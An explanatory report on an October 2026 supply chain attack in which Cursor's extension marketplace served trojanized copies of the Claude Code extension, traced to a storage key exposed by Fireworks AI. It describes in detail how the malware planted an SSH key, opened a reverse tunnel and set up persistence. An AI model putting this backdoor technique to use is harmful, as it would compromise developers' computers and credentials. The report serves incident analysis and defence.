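# Cursor's response to the malicious Claude Code extension: investigation, impact estimate and remediation

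## What happened in Cursor's extension marketplace on October 29, 2026?

On October 29, 2026, an attacker planted malicious copies of the Claude Code extension in the extension marketplace of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. An extension runs inside the editor with the user's permissions, so it can read the user's files and start programs on their computer. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the genuine Claude Code, had no part in the malicious copies. The copies stayed up for about 11 hours, and Cursor estimated that at most 5,000 people may have received one. Two weeks later, Cursor published its findings, which traced the attack to a key that Fireworks AI, one of its suppliers, had exposed.

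### Cursor and Claude Code

Cursor is a code editor built as a fork of Microsoft's widely used Visual Studio Code (VS Code), meaning that it is a separate program developed from a copy of VS Code's source code. Cursor explained in its early documentation that it built a standalone application instead of a VS Code extension to have more control over the editor, and so more room for AI features. Those features now include chat that draws on the whole project, code completion and, according to Real Python's *Cursor*, an interface for running several AI agents. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, editing files and running commands as they go.

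Cursor is a fork of VS Code and keeps much of it, which is why an extension that Anthropic wrote for VS Code also runs in Cursor. The keyboard shortcuts are the same, and according to Cursor's *Migrate from VS Code*, a new user can import settings and extensions with one click.

SpaceX acquired Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, in an all-share merger that took effect on August 14, 2026 (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*). Cursor dated the start of the process to April, when it announced a partnership with SpaceXAI to speed up the training of its models. The attack came about eleven weeks after the merger. The new ownership explains why Cursor listed Grok Bot and other SpaceX products in its statements among the things the attacker did not touch.

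Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is available as a command-line program and as an extension that runs the same agent in a panel of the code editor. In the panel, a developer can describe a task, read the agent's plan and accept or reject its edits. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code in VS Code*, the extension contains its own copy of the command-line program and takes its version number from that copy.

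Cursor comes with its own agents, but some developers also run Claude Code in it, probably because they already pay Anthropic and like Cursor as an editor. Claude Code works with any paid Claude subscription, and Anthropic provides an install link for Cursor next to the one for VS Code.

### How an extension gets from its publisher to an editor

VS Code users get their extensions from Microsoft's Visual Studio Marketplace. Cursor is a fork of VS Code's open source code, but it cannot rely on that marketplace because Microsoft's (2025) terms of use allow people to install the marketplace's extensions only in Microsoft products, such as Visual Studio, VS Code and GitHub Codespaces.

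Open VSX is a public alternative to Microsoft's extension store, run by the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects. In a 2021 introduction to the registry, the foundation wrote that developers may use Open VSX extensions with any tool that supports them, unlike extensions from Microsoft's store. The editors VSCodium, Gitpod and Eclipse Theia already used the registry by default at that time. Publishers must sign an agreement with the foundation and attach a license to each extension.

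For someone using Claude Code in Cursor, a new version normally travels like this:

1. Anthropic uploads the version to Open VSX, and separately to Microsoft's store.
2. Cursor copies the package from Open VSX. A reply on Cursor's user forum, in the thread *Extension not searchable / stuck on old version in Cursor Marketplace*, describes the service as a mirror that syncs periodically, so new versions can take some time to show up.
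3. Cursor keeps its copy in a cache, a store of files ready for delivery. According to Cursor's *Extensions*, automated tools check each extension for malware and signs of tampering before the marketplace lists it or serves it as a download.
4. The editor on the developer's computer downloads the package from Cursor's service, with no direct contact with Open VSX, and activates it.

Anthropic controls only the first step. It warns in its documentation that extension marketplaces are third-party software, which it does not endorse, maintain or audit. From the second step on, a Cursor user depends on Cursor to deliver the file that the publisher uploaded.

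Cursor wrote in its November 13 report, *An update on our recent security incident*, that the attacker had put the malicious files directly on the cache and that Open VSX never had the malware. A developer who looked up Claude Code on Open VSX that day would have found nothing wrong with it, even though Cursor was serving the malicious files under the same name. Editors that fetch extensions straight from Open VSX were therefore not exposed to these files.

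VS Code has long updated extensions automatically. According to an archived copy of Microsoft's documentation page *Extension Marketplace*, the editor checks for new versions and installs them unless the user turns this off. A bad version can therefore spread to computers whose owners did nothing that day.

Since Microsoft released VS Code 1.123 on June 3, 2026, the editor has waited two hours before automatically installing a newly published extension version, according to InfoQ's *VS Code 1.123 Adds Two-Hour Extension Update Delay* (2026). The delay is meant to give people time to notice a malicious release and withdraw it. Users can still update by hand without waiting. GitHub (2026), which Microsoft owns, listed the delay among the editor's new features in July.

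Cursor has a comparable setting, the install cooldown, which holds back a version until a chosen number of hours after its publication. Team administrators can impose it on the whole team, and individuals can set it for themselves. The default is zero hours, so Cursor users had no waiting period unless someone had changed the setting. This is why Cursor's *Security notice*, its first public statement on the attack, addresses people who "installed or updated" the extension. Those who updated may not have known that they had received anything.

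### Two marketplaces with similar names

Cursor runs two catalogues with similar names. The attack involved the Cursor VS Code extension marketplace, which people reach through the Extensions panel in the editor. The Cursor Marketplace is a separate catalogue of plugins on Cursor's website, and Cursor says the attack did not affect its plugins.

People often confuse Cursor's extension service with its plugin catalogue, and Cursor has done so too. The forum reply about periodic syncing calls the extension service "Cursor Marketplace", which is the plugin catalogue's name. Press reports were also imprecise. The summary of *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) refers to "the Cursor marketplace". Cursor's revised notice of October 30 (published in Japanese as *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*) called the unaffected items "extensions" from the website's marketplace,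 while its November report called them "plugins". Developers who had installed plugins from the website but nothing from the Extensions panel had no reason to worry about this attack.

### Eleven hours and eight minutes

At about 2:27 am Pacific time on Thursday, October 29, Cursor's extension marketplace began serving copies of Claude Code that the attacker had modified. The copies were labeled versions 2.1.312 and 2.1.313 and came in builds for Windows and macOS. The added code collected details about the computer and tried to install an SSH backdoor, a hidden way for the attacker to log in remotely. Cursor removed the copies at about 1:35 pm, after an exposure window of 11 hours and 8 minutes, and then shut down the whole marketplace as a precaution. It later rebuilt and restored the marketplace.

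The window covered most or all of an ordinary working day in both New York (5:27 am to 4:35 pm) and London (9:27 am to 8:35 pm). In California it opened while most people were asleep, but an editor left running overnight could still have fetched an update. Cursor describes both the start and end times as approximate, and the November report rounds the window's length to "approximately 11 hours".

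Cursor's notice first named only version 2.1.313. The next day's revision, timestamped 11:30 am Pacific on October 30, added 2.1.312 and specified the two operating systems. It also corrected the file hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents that let an administrator recognize that exact file. Cursor had first listed one hash for the malicious Windows package of 2.1.313, but the revision assigned that hash to 2.1.312 and gave a new one for 2.1.313. Anyone who checked their computer against only the first version of the notice used an incomplete list, and the revised list is the one to use.

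The extension takes its version number from the Claude Code program inside it, so 2.1.312 and 2.1.313 looked like two more routine releases. Cursor said it had no evidence of any problem with other versions or with Anthropic's official distribution.

### Credentials, SSH and persistence

Security writers call this kind of operation a supply chain attack. The attacker tampers with software before it reaches the victims, who then install it themselves through a channel they trust.

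A credential, such as a password, key or token, proves to a computer system that a person or program may use it. When one service fetches data from another, it usually presents an API key, a long string of characters that works much like a password. Anyone with a copy of a credential can generally use it, and the system may be unable to tell a thief from the owner. To "rotate" a credential means to issue a new one and cancel the old, so that stolen copies stop working. Credentials matter here because the attacker used a stolen one to reach Cursor's cache, and because developers' computers tend to hold many, since writing software involves logging in to code repositories, cloud services and databases.

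SSH (Secure Shell) is a standard tool that administrators use to log in to a computer over a network and run commands. It often relies on a pair of matching keys instead of a password. The person logging in holds the private key, and the computer keeps a list of the public keys it will accept. An attacker can create an SSH backdoor by adding their own public key to that list. If the computer accepts SSH connections, the attacker can then log in as though the owner had given permission.

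The malicious copies of Claude Code tried to set up a reverse SSH tunnel, in which the victim's computer opens a connection to the attacker's server and the attacker then tries to log in by sending traffic back through it. This gets around home routers and company firewalls, which tend to block connections from outside but allow those started by a computer inside.

Persistence means changing a computer so that malicious code starts again after a restart, or keeps running after the program that installed it is gone. Malware can do this with operating system features that start programs automatically, such as scheduled tasks on Windows. An extension normally stops when the user closes the editor, and uninstalling it removes its code. The attacker's version tried to leave separate scripts on the computer, so Cursor warned that uninstalling the extension might not be enough.

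Indicators of compromise are traces that an attack leaves behind, such as file names, hashes, network addresses or, in this case, an unfamiliar SSH key. Administrators search for them to check whether the attack reached a particular computer.

### October or November?

The attack took place on October 29. Headlines from mid-November can give the impression of a later or second attack because much of the coverage followed Cursor's report on its investigation, published on November 13. *Cursor victime d'une cyberattaque* (Lazzaroni, 2026) and Windows Forum's *Cursor Links Claude Code Extension Attack to Fireworks AI Breach* (2026) both appeared on November 14, and Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l'origine d'une cyberattaque* (2026) followed on November 16. Earlier reporters, including Arghire on November 2, had only the security notice, so they could not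 name Fireworks AI as the starting point.

Cursor's documents give publication dates for the notice that are one day apart. The notice is dated October 29 and describes the events as having happened "today", but Cursor's November report gives its publication date as October 30. The revision, which was the first text to name both malicious versions, certainly dates from October 30.

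## What did the malicious extension do to a computer, and could the attacker log in?

The attacker probably could not log in to most of the computers that received the malicious extension, because the extension could not turn on their SSH service. It still added the attacker's key, left scripts that survived a restart and sent details of the computer to the attacker. On a Mac where SSH was already running, the failure to turn it on would not have prevented a login, and Cursor's explanation of why logins would fail does not cover that case. As of November 20, there were no known reports of a login.

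### Who examined the malware

Two outside groups published analyses of the extension on October 30, both covering only version 2.1.313. Phorion, which makes security monitoring software for Macs, had detected the backdoor. Its chief executive, Calum Hall, wrote *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (2026), which focuses on macOS and covers Windows and Linux more briefly. OpenSourceMalware, which reports on malicious open-source packages, published *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) by its researcher Paul McCarty. McCarty used static analysis, which means he read the code without running it, so his report shows what the code attempts but not necessarily which attempts succeed on a real computer.

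The file's origin was unclear at first. OpenSourceMalware wrote that its copy came from Open VSX but that it had not established the origin. Markovic (2026) reported in *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* that Phorion had also found its copy on Open VSX, whereas Hall's article places it in Cursor's marketplace. Cursor later ruled out Open VSX. The attacker's public key in OpenSourceMalware's article is identical to the one in Cursor's notice, so both describe the same malware, and the confusion about its origin does not weaken the analysis of the code.

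Microsoft also published an analysis. According to *An 11-hour wait would have stopped the Claude Code extension backdoor* (Heaton, 2026), that analysis confirmed that the malicious versions never appeared in Microsoft's extension store or on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages.

### What the code did, in order

The attacker changed a single file. According to OpenSourceMalware, the rest of the extension matched the genuine version, including Anthropic's own program inside it, so a developer would have seen Claude Code working as usual. The attacker had inserted 66 lines at the top of the extension's main JavaScript file, ahead of Anthropic's code. Those lines worked as follows:

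1. **Start.** The code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. The user did not have to open Claude Code or type anything. The code suppressed nearly all errors, so a step could fail without a visible warning and without stopping the later steps.
2. **Collect details.** It gathered the computer's name, the username, the operating system and processor type, the home and working folders, and the email address that the developer had set in Git, the version control tool. It also listed the names of up to 40 environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start and in which developers often keep secrets. It picked names containing terms such as KEY, TOKEN, SECRET or AWS. It did not send the values.
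3. **Add a key.** It added the attacker's public key to the user's list of accepted SSH keys, a file named `authorized_keys`. The key carried the harmless-looking label `svc-telemetry`.
4. **Switch on SSH.** On a Mac, it tried to turn on Remote Login, Apple's name for the SSH service. On Windows it tried to install and start an SSH server, and on Linux it tried several commands for starting one.
5. **Open a reverse tunnel.** It opened the tunnel with a second key, embedded in the code, that let the victim's computer log in to the attacker's server. If the connection dropped, it tried again after 60 seconds.
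6. **Install persistence.** On a Mac, it created a LaunchAgent, a file that makes macOS start a program automatically, with a name imitating an Apple component. On Windows it tried to create a scheduled task named SysMon with full system rights, and fell back on a script in the user's Startup folder. On Linux it added an entry to the system's task scheduler. These scripts kept reopening the tunnel even when the editor was closed.
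7. **Report back.** After a delay of 1.5 seconds, it looked up the computer's public internet address and sent the collected details to the attacker's server over an unencrypted connection. According to Cursor, this report included the status of the backdoor.

The code ran when the extension loaded, so it would presumably have run again each time the developer restarted the editor with the extension still installed. It checked for the key's label before adding the key, which avoided duplicates.

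OpenSourceMalware found that the code downloaded no further malware and discarded the server's replies. But if the tunnel worked and the computer was running an SSH service, the attacker could still have issued commands and copied files by hand, as The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) points out. That access would have exposed the values of the environment variables and the developer's source code and saved credentials. Hall told Markovic that the variable names showed the attacker which computers held cloud credentials or API tokens, and so which ones to target first.

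### Why SSH usually stayed off

The malware could not raise its own privileges, so it could do only what the user's editor could do. It could add a key to the user's own file, open an outgoing connection and leave a startup script, but starting a system service such as SSH normally requires administrator rights.

Hall also found a mistake in the Mac code. The malware checked whether Remote Login was off and tried to turn the service on only if the output contained the word "Off". But when a program without administrator rights runs this check, macOS returns an error message that does not contain that word, so the malware continued as if SSH were already running.

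On most Macs the mistake probably made no difference, because the next command would have failed anyway. That command tried to get administrator rights without prompting for a password, which works only if the user has set up the Mac to allow it or has recently entered the password. Where either was true, the attacker's mistake may have kept SSH off.

The Windows code seems to have had an error of its own. It passed the command for setting up the SSH server to a Unix command interpreter, which a standard Windows installation does not have at the expected location. If Hall is right, the SSH server would have stayed off even when someone started Cursor as an administrator.

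OpenSourceMalware mentions neither error. It notes only that the attempts to start SSH might fail without sufficient privileges, and it describes the result as persistent remote access. That fairly describes what the attacker wanted, but Hall's findings suggest that the code did not achieve it on many computers.

### Was Cursor right that logins would fail?

In its first notice, Cursor described adding the key, switching on SSH and opening the tunnel as one step. It wrote that errors in the malicious code would make this step fail "outside of highly unusual circumstances" in which Cursor had started with administrator privileges. Bot Mutiny's *Cursor Says Malicious Claude Code Extension on Its Marketplace Tried to Install* (2026) reported on November 1 that the revised notice kept this claim.

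The claim is too broad if read literally. Later in the same notice, Cursor confirmed that the extension still added the attacker's key, installed persistence and sent the host details on computers where it lacked administrator rights. On those computers, it failed only to switch on SSH. Cursor also told users to look for the attacker's key to determine whether the malware had reached them.

Cursor then argued that the extension lacked the administrator rights to turn on SSH on most Macs and Windows computers, so the attacker "could not have logged in through the tunnel". That conclusion holds only if SSH was off before the attack. Where SSH was already running, the malware didn't need to turn it on, so neither the coding errors nor the missing rights would have stopped the attacker.

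Hall says that on Macs, the backdoor was "ready and waiting" if the user already had Remote Login on or turned it on later. Markovic repeated the warning on October 30. Cursor did not mention this possibility when it explained why the step would fail.

Combining Cursor's notice with Hall's analysis gives roughly this picture for the time when the attacker's server was running:

| Computer | Did the malware plant its key and send its report? | Could the attacker log in? |
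|---|---|---|
| Mac with Remote Login off | Yes | No, unless the user turned it on later |
| Mac with Remote Login already on | Yes | Yes, with that user's rights |
| Mac where Cursor ran with administrator rights | Yes | Probably |
| Windows with no SSH server running | Yes | Probably not |
| Windows with an SSH server already running | Yes | Possibly |

The last row is the least certain, because neither Hall nor OpenSourceMalware discusses it. Windows normally reads the SSH keys of administrator accounts from a separate system file, but in both analyses the malware writes only to the user's own file. A developer with an administrator account may therefore have been safe even with SSH running, though this would need a test. Cursor's check for Windows covers both files.

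Remote Login is off by default on a Mac, so probably only a minority of the affected Macs were exposed. Developers have more reason than most people to turn it on, for example to reach an office computer from home. Neither Cursor nor the two research groups estimated how many of the affected computers had SSH running. A network that blocked outgoing SSH connections would also have stopped the tunnel.

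The attacker could no longer connect through the tunnel once the hosting company took the attacker's server offline, but the planted key remained. If a computer was running SSH, anyone with the matching private key could still log in if they could reach the computer directly, for instance from the same office network.

### Did the malware affect Linux?

Both outside analyses describe Linux code, and Hall's summary calls the backdoor a threat to macOS, Linux and Windows. But Cursor named only Windows and macOS builds as malicious, and provided checks and clean-up scripts only for those two systems.

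Both accounts can be correct. The Claude Code extension comes in separate packages for different operating systems, and the attacker may have inserted the same code in each package they altered, including Linux instructions that a Mac or Windows computer would never run. If so, the Linux code existed, but Cursor never delivered it to a Linux computer. Cursor has not given this explanation, and neither outside analysis identifies a malicious package built for Linux.

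If a malicious Linux build reached users, the attacker may have had a better chance of logging in than on a Mac, because Linux computers used for development often have SSH running already. Hall also reported no error in the Linux code like those in the Mac and Windows code, although starting the SSH service on Linux would still have required sufficient rights.

### Did anyone log in?

The Hacker News reported on October 30, only a day after the attack, that researchers had seen no further malware delivered after the first infection. But an attacker who logged in by hand could have copied files without installing anything.

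Cursor's November 13 report did not describe any login to a user's computer or any theft through the backdoor. Cursor wrote that it last saw attacker activity on November 1 and blocked it. This seems to refer to Cursor's own systems. A week later, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) still described an "attempted" SSH backdoor.

The lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody logged in, because Cursor does not run its users' computers and a login with an accepted key can look like ordinary use. In its first notice, Cursor warned that the limited data collection "does not rule out later credential access over the backdoor", and it advised affected users to replace their credentials.

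The attacker's server may hold the best evidence. It received the malware's status reports and the incoming tunnels, so any surviving records could show which computers connected and perhaps which ones the attacker entered. Cursor has not published any findings from the server.

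## How did the attacker get into the marketplace?

The attacker used a stolen Cursor credential to put the malicious files in the marketplace's cache. According to Cursor, a series of earlier thefts led to the theft of that credential, starting with a storage key that Fireworks AI had exposed. Before Cursor published this account on November 13, some outsiders suspected a break-in at Anthropic.

### Early suspicion fell on Anthropic

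OpenSourceMalware began its October 30 article by announcing that the official Claude Code extension had been compromised. It identified an Anthropic employee as the owner of the extension's Open VSX listing but said it did not know whether the attacker had compromised that person or another part of the publishing process. As a precaution, it also filed a threat report on the same version in Microsoft's store, though it could confirm only that its own copy was malicious. Later in the article, it cautioned that a malicious file does not by itself prove a compromise of Anthropic's releases.

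Hall also called the attack a compromise of the official extension, and The Hacker News used "official" in its headline. Both placed the malicious copy in Cursor's marketplace, so their wording was misleading but not exactly wrong. The attacker had altered a copy of the official extension and left the version Anthropic distributed unchanged. Hall added that Cursor had pulled version 2.1.313 from npm and Microsoft's store as well, which suggested the malware had spread there too. Cursor runs neither service, and Microsoft's analysis found no malicious version in either.

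The bad package appeared under Anthropic's name, so it was reasonable to suspect that someone had hijacked Anthropic's publishing account. Cursor's marketplace normally passes on whatever the publisher has uploaded to Open VSX, and many attacks on software packages start with a hijacked account. If this one had, people who used Claude Code in VS Code or VSCodium might also have had to check their computers.

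Socket, a company that scans open-source packages for malware, was more careful. Its article *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026), published minutes before OpenSourceMalware's, examined registry records alongside the first claims about how the extension had spread. These records list the versions that passed through a registry, so they are better evidence of a file's origin than the publisher's name on the package, which an attacker can copy.

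A member of Anthropic's technical staff posted on X that the versions in Anthropic's official channels were fine and that the attack affected only Cursor users. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that The Register quoted the post. Cursor had also written in its first notice that Anthropic did not develop the malicious version. Anthropic could check its own releases but could not see Cursor's cache, so its employee could not explain how the files got there.

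Cursor said in its November report that the attacker had written the files directly to the cache. Anthropic and the Eclipse Foundation therefore had no malicious release to notice or withdraw. OpenSourceMalware believed its copy came from Open VSX, but it probably confused the two sources because the extension has the same identifier in both places.

### The key Cursor gave to Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI runs AI models for other companies. It was founded in 2022 and has more than 10,000 customers, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Cursor used it to train models and to run trained models that answer users' requests (inference).

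Cursor shared data with Fireworks through a storage bucket, a kind of online folder that programs can open with a key. Cursor gave Fireworks a key, Fireworks exposed it, and the attacker used it to copy data from the bucket.

The bucket was read-only, so someone with the key could copy files but not change or delete them. That limit seems to have held, but this attacker only needed to read the files.

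The missing control at this step was probably a limit on where the key could be used. After the attack, Cursor expanded network restrictions across its service providers so that thieves could not use its credentials from unexpected locations. This suggests the bucket had no such restriction, or only a weak one. Even a strict restriction might have failed, because an attacker also ran programs on Fireworks' own development machines in October. If the requests for Cursor's data came from those machines, they could have looked like normal use.

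A key that expired after a few hours would have given the attacker less time. Cursor has not said how long this one was valid.

### Credentials in old coding sessions

The bucket held coding agent traces, or records of sessions with Cursor's AI agent. Most were from 2025, and all came from sessions outside Privacy Mode that Cursor had permission to use for model training. Cursor said the bucket stored data for historical offline analysis, so the attacker could not use it to watch current sessions.

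Most of these traces were therefore at least nine months old when the attacker reached Cursor's marketplace. Deleting them after training, or ending Fireworks' access to them, would have left less to steal. Cursor has not said whether Fireworks still needed the data. According to Cursor, Privacy Mode prevented the attacker from getting the prompts and code of people who used it.

Passwords and keys can easily end up in traces, for example when a developer pastes a key into a prompt or the agent opens a configuration file that contains a database password. Redacting a trace means blanking out these secrets before storing or sharing it. Cursor wrote that a small number of traces contained unredacted credentials and fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed.

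Redaction failed, and the few secrets it missed were enough for the attacker to get into the marketplace. It probably caught most secrets, because automated filters are good at spotting keys in well-known formats, but they can miss a plain password or an unusual token.

The attacker then used these credentials to get into tools that Cursor used. Cursor did not say whose credentials they were. The simplest explanation is that some belonged to Cursor's staff, who presumably write code in Cursor and may have had Privacy Mode off. If so, the training data that Cursor shared with its supplier included a Cursor employee's session.

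Whoever owned the credentials, at least one still worked in the fall of 2026. If it came from one of the 2025 traces, nobody had replaced it for most of a year. Regular rotation might have stopped the attack even though the key had been stolen and the redaction was incomplete.

### From Cursor's internal tools to the cache

Cursor called the tools "SaaS tools", meaning software that other companies host and Cursor uses over the internet. It did not name them. From these tools, according to Cursor, the attacker accessed:

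- some archived source code repositories that Cursor did not use in production, a few of which contained business contact information
- a limited number of support records and emails involving customers
- figures on how people used Cursor's products, along with contact details
- summaries of some users' chats with the coding agent
- some credentials that users had sent to Cursor's support team

The stolen credentials seem to have been enough to log in. A second login step or a location check might have stopped the attacker, but access tokens for software services often work without either. The credentials in the support data point to another gap. Users send passwords and keys when they ask for help, and a support team that deletes them after solving the problem leaves fewer for an attacker to steal.

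On October 29, the attacker used another stolen credential to write to the marketplace cache. Cursor said only that this credential came from exposed data from an internal system. The archived repositories are the most likely source, because developers sometimes leave credentials in source code and few people look at archived projects. Cursor's later decision to scan all its repositories for secrets is consistent with this, although many companies would do the same after any theft of credentials. The credentials from support requests are a less likely source, since a customer's password would not normally give access to Cursor's cache.

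If the credential did come from archived code, Cursor had retired the code without revoking the credential. Cursor also seems to have let anyone with a single credential change files that went straight to users' editors, without approval from a second person or system.

The marketplace's automated malware check didn't stop the malicious files either, most likely because they never went through it. The attacker put them where Cursor stores packages that have already passed. A comparison with Open VSX just before delivery would have caught the problem, since Open VSX had either a different file under the same version number or no such version.

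Cursor ships its editor and official updates from a separate code hosting system, which it says the attacker never accessed. The attacker also didn't get any of the signing keys that prove an update is genuine. With access to both, the attacker might have been able to send malware to every Cursor user, instead of only to those who downloaded one extension that day.

Cursor also listed "the production systems and infrastructure that run Cursor" as unaffected. That is hard to reconcile with the attack, because the marketplace cache was delivering files to users, and most engineers would call that a production system. Cursor presumably meant the servers behind the editor and its AI features.

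Cursor checked the other extensions in the marketplace and found them all authentic. It has not said whether the credential would have let the attacker change them too, or why the attacker picked Claude Code. One possible reason is that its users often have keys for paid AI models on their computers. Criminals can sell access to such models, and Fireworks says a group that sells such access was behind at least one of its own breaches.

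### Fireworks AI's two breaches

Fireworks discovered the first breach on October 6. Someone was using its internal credentials to read settings for evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs. According to the summary of the company's first bulletin in *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), these settings included API keys and tokens that customers had stored with Fireworks. The company said at the time that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic.

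Fireworks published that bulletin on October 9 and reported a larger loss on November 9. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, which investigates break-ins, had found that the breach also affected account and billing information. For a limited set of customers, the attacker had also reached secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Fireworks still had no evidence of leaked prompts, outputs or inference traffic, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026).

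The November bulletin disclosed another breach. On October 23, an attacker compromised a cloud provider that hosted research and development machines for Fireworks. The next day, the attacker went through the provider to run an unauthorized program on those machines, which exposed more customer data. 杨 reported that Fireworks detected the intrusion the same day. Fireworks had seen no successful break-in to its customer-facing systems since October 25.

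A person familiar with the matter said the October 24 breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data, according to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The figure covers all of Fireworks' customers, and the story gives no indication of how many files related to Cursor.

Fireworks blamed a financially motivated criminal group for the breach it found on October 6. It described the activity as LLMjacking, in which thieves steal access to large language models and resell it while the victim pays for the use. Google's security researchers have seen the fraudulent charges exceed $100,000 in a single day, according to Greig.

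It is less clear who carried out the October 24 breach. Claims Journal reported that Fireworks did not say who was responsible, while 杨 attributed both breaches to the same group. Greig quoted Fireworks as writing that "the unauthorized third party" reached its development machines. The phrase could refer to the same attacker, but it does not identify anyone.

Cursor has not named its attacker either. The malicious extension looked for the names of settings that hold keys and tokens. A group that resells AI access might want those, but so would almost any thief. Criminals also often sell stolen credentials, so whoever took Cursor's key from Fireworks may not have attacked the marketplace.

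### Which breach exposed Cursor's key?

No published source shows which breach exposed the key. Cursor wrote only that Fireworks had exposed it, and linked to the page where Fireworks posts all its security bulletins. Cursor did not say when the key was stolen or when the bucket was copied.

The breach found on October 6 seems somewhat more likely. The attacker was reading secrets that customers had stored with Fireworks, and a customer might well store the key to a storage bucket there. That breach would also have given the attacker more than three weeks to search the traces, get into Cursor's tools and prepare the malicious extension. The October 24 breach would have left only five days, though that might be enough for someone using automated tools.

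The Uber incident also points to the earlier breach. According to David, an attacker used the supplier's valid credentials on October 7 to read driver's license data from cloud storage that Uber had set up for the supplier. The supplier told Uber on October 9, and Uber cut the connection. So an attacker had access to at least one customer's storage well before October 24.

But if Fireworks was warning customers by October 9 and had known about Cursor's key, the key might have been canceled within days. A key that still worked in late October would fit better with theft in the later breach, when the attacker reached development machines that may have held their own keys. This argument is weak, because Fireworks was slow to find all the affected customers. Notion (2026), which makes workplace software, first heard from Fireworks on November 2 and did not learn until four days later that the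 exposed files might include customer data.

David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused the incidents at Cursor, Uber and Notion. Fireworks has also not explained how the attacker got its internal credentials, so how the attack began is still unknown.

The consequences differed a lot between the three customers. Uber lost driver's license data from storage it had built for its supplier, and its security alerts never went off. Notion lost transcripts of AI chats that it had given Fireworks to classify. This affected fewer than 1% of its workspaces, and Notion says nobody breached its own systems. Cursor's shared storage resembled Uber's but also contained working credentials, which the attacker used to get into Cursor's own tools and, from there, to reach its users.

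### What can outsiders confirm?

Outsiders can confirm the two ends of the story, the breaches at Fireworks and the malicious extension, but almost nothing in between.

| Claim | Made by | Outside support |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's marketplace served a malicious copy of Claude Code | Cursor | Strong: Hall traced the malware there and analyzed it |
| Open VSX never had the malware | Cursor | Mixed: Microsoft found none in its own store, but OpenSourceMalware said its copy came from Open VSX |
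| Attackers breached Fireworks in October | Fireworks | Strong: Uber and Notion reported losses of their own |
| Fireworks exposed Cursor's key | Cursor | Partial: Fireworks named Cursor as a customer it was working with on the incident, according to Claims Journal, but did not mention a key |
| The attacker went from the traces to Cursor's tools and then to the cache | Cursor | None |

Cursor and its software suppliers hold the access logs that would contain the evidence for the last row. Cursor hired outside forensics experts to support its investigation but did not name them in its report or attach their findings.

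Cursor's outline of the attack is probably right, because most of the steps it describes are its own failures, which it had little reason to invent. These include secrets left in shared data and a stolen credential that could change what users downloaded. Cursor does have an interest in drawing attention to Fireworks, and its account opens with "It started at Fireworks." Its statements about what the attacker did not reach deserve more caution, because they help Cursor and no outsider has been able to check them.

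## When did Cursor know, and what did it do and disclose?

Cursor removed the malicious extension on the afternoon of October 29 and warned users publicly within about a day. Its November report gives no date for when Cursor first detected the intruder, but lists that detection before the marketplace attack, so Cursor may already have known about a break-in when the malicious copies went up. The public learned of the wider data theft on November 13, fifteen days after the attack.

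### The response in order

All times below are Pacific and come from Cursor.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| No date given | Cursor's monitoring systems detect unauthorized activity. Cursor deactivates the key it had issued to Fireworks and starts replacing credentials |
| October 29, about 2:27 am | The marketplace starts serving the malicious copies |
| October 29, about 1:35 pm | Cursor removes them, then shuts down the whole marketplace |
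| October 29 or 30 | Cursor publishes its security notice |
| October 30 | Cursor starts contacting affected users and team administrators in the app and by email |
| October 30, 11:30 am | Cursor revises the notice |
| November 1 | Cursor blocks the last attacker activity it has seen |
| November 13 | Cursor publishes the findings of its investigation |

Cursor had finished much of the urgent work before it published anything. It wrote in the first version of the notice that it had blocked further downloads, checked that the other extensions were intact, replaced its keys, rebuilt the marketplace and put it back online. So the marketplace was probably down for hours rather than days.

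The attacker's server was also offline by then. Cursor had asked the cloud provider hosting it to take it down. All the malicious copies contacted the same internet address, so the takedown cut off every infected computer. Cursor did not say when the takedown happened. Removing the extension only stopped new downloads, and computers that already had the malware remained in danger until the server went down, so their period of risk may have lasted longer than the 11 hours Cursor reports.

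Cursor also turned off some internal systems and product features as a precaution. It said the shutdowns went "well beyond what the evidence required" and that it restored each service once it was safe. It did not name the features or say when the shutdowns happened. It also did not say when it hired the outside forensics experts, so it is unclear whether they were involved in the first days, when logs and other evidence are easiest to preserve.

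The attacker was still active on November 1, three days after Cursor removed the extension. Cursor blocked an attempt that day but did not describe it. The attacker may have been trying stolen credentials that Cursor had already canceled, or looking for another way in.

### Did Cursor know before October 29?

Cursor set out its November findings in a numbered list that covers, in order, the theft from Fireworks, the detection, the malicious extension, the notices to customers and the containment. Cursor gave dates for the extension and the first customer notices, but not for the detection.

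If the list is in chronological order, Cursor was already responding to a break-in when the attacker reached the marketplace. It had deactivated the Fireworks key and started canceling stolen credentials, but had not yet canceled the one that could change the marketplace cache. This is plausible, because a company of Cursor's size has many credentials and Cursor said it replaced the exposed ones in order of risk. It may not have known that the attacker had this one. But this order would also mean that the malicious files stayed up for 11 hours while Cursor was looking for an intruder.

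The order in which Cursor lists its actions supports this reading. If Cursor had started from a strange file in the cache, it would have had to work backwards through its internal tools and the old coding sessions, and would have reached the Fireworks key last. Yet Cursor mentions deactivating that key first, directly after becoming aware of the activity. It may have listed its actions in a convenient order, or a warning from Fireworks may have pointed it to the key.

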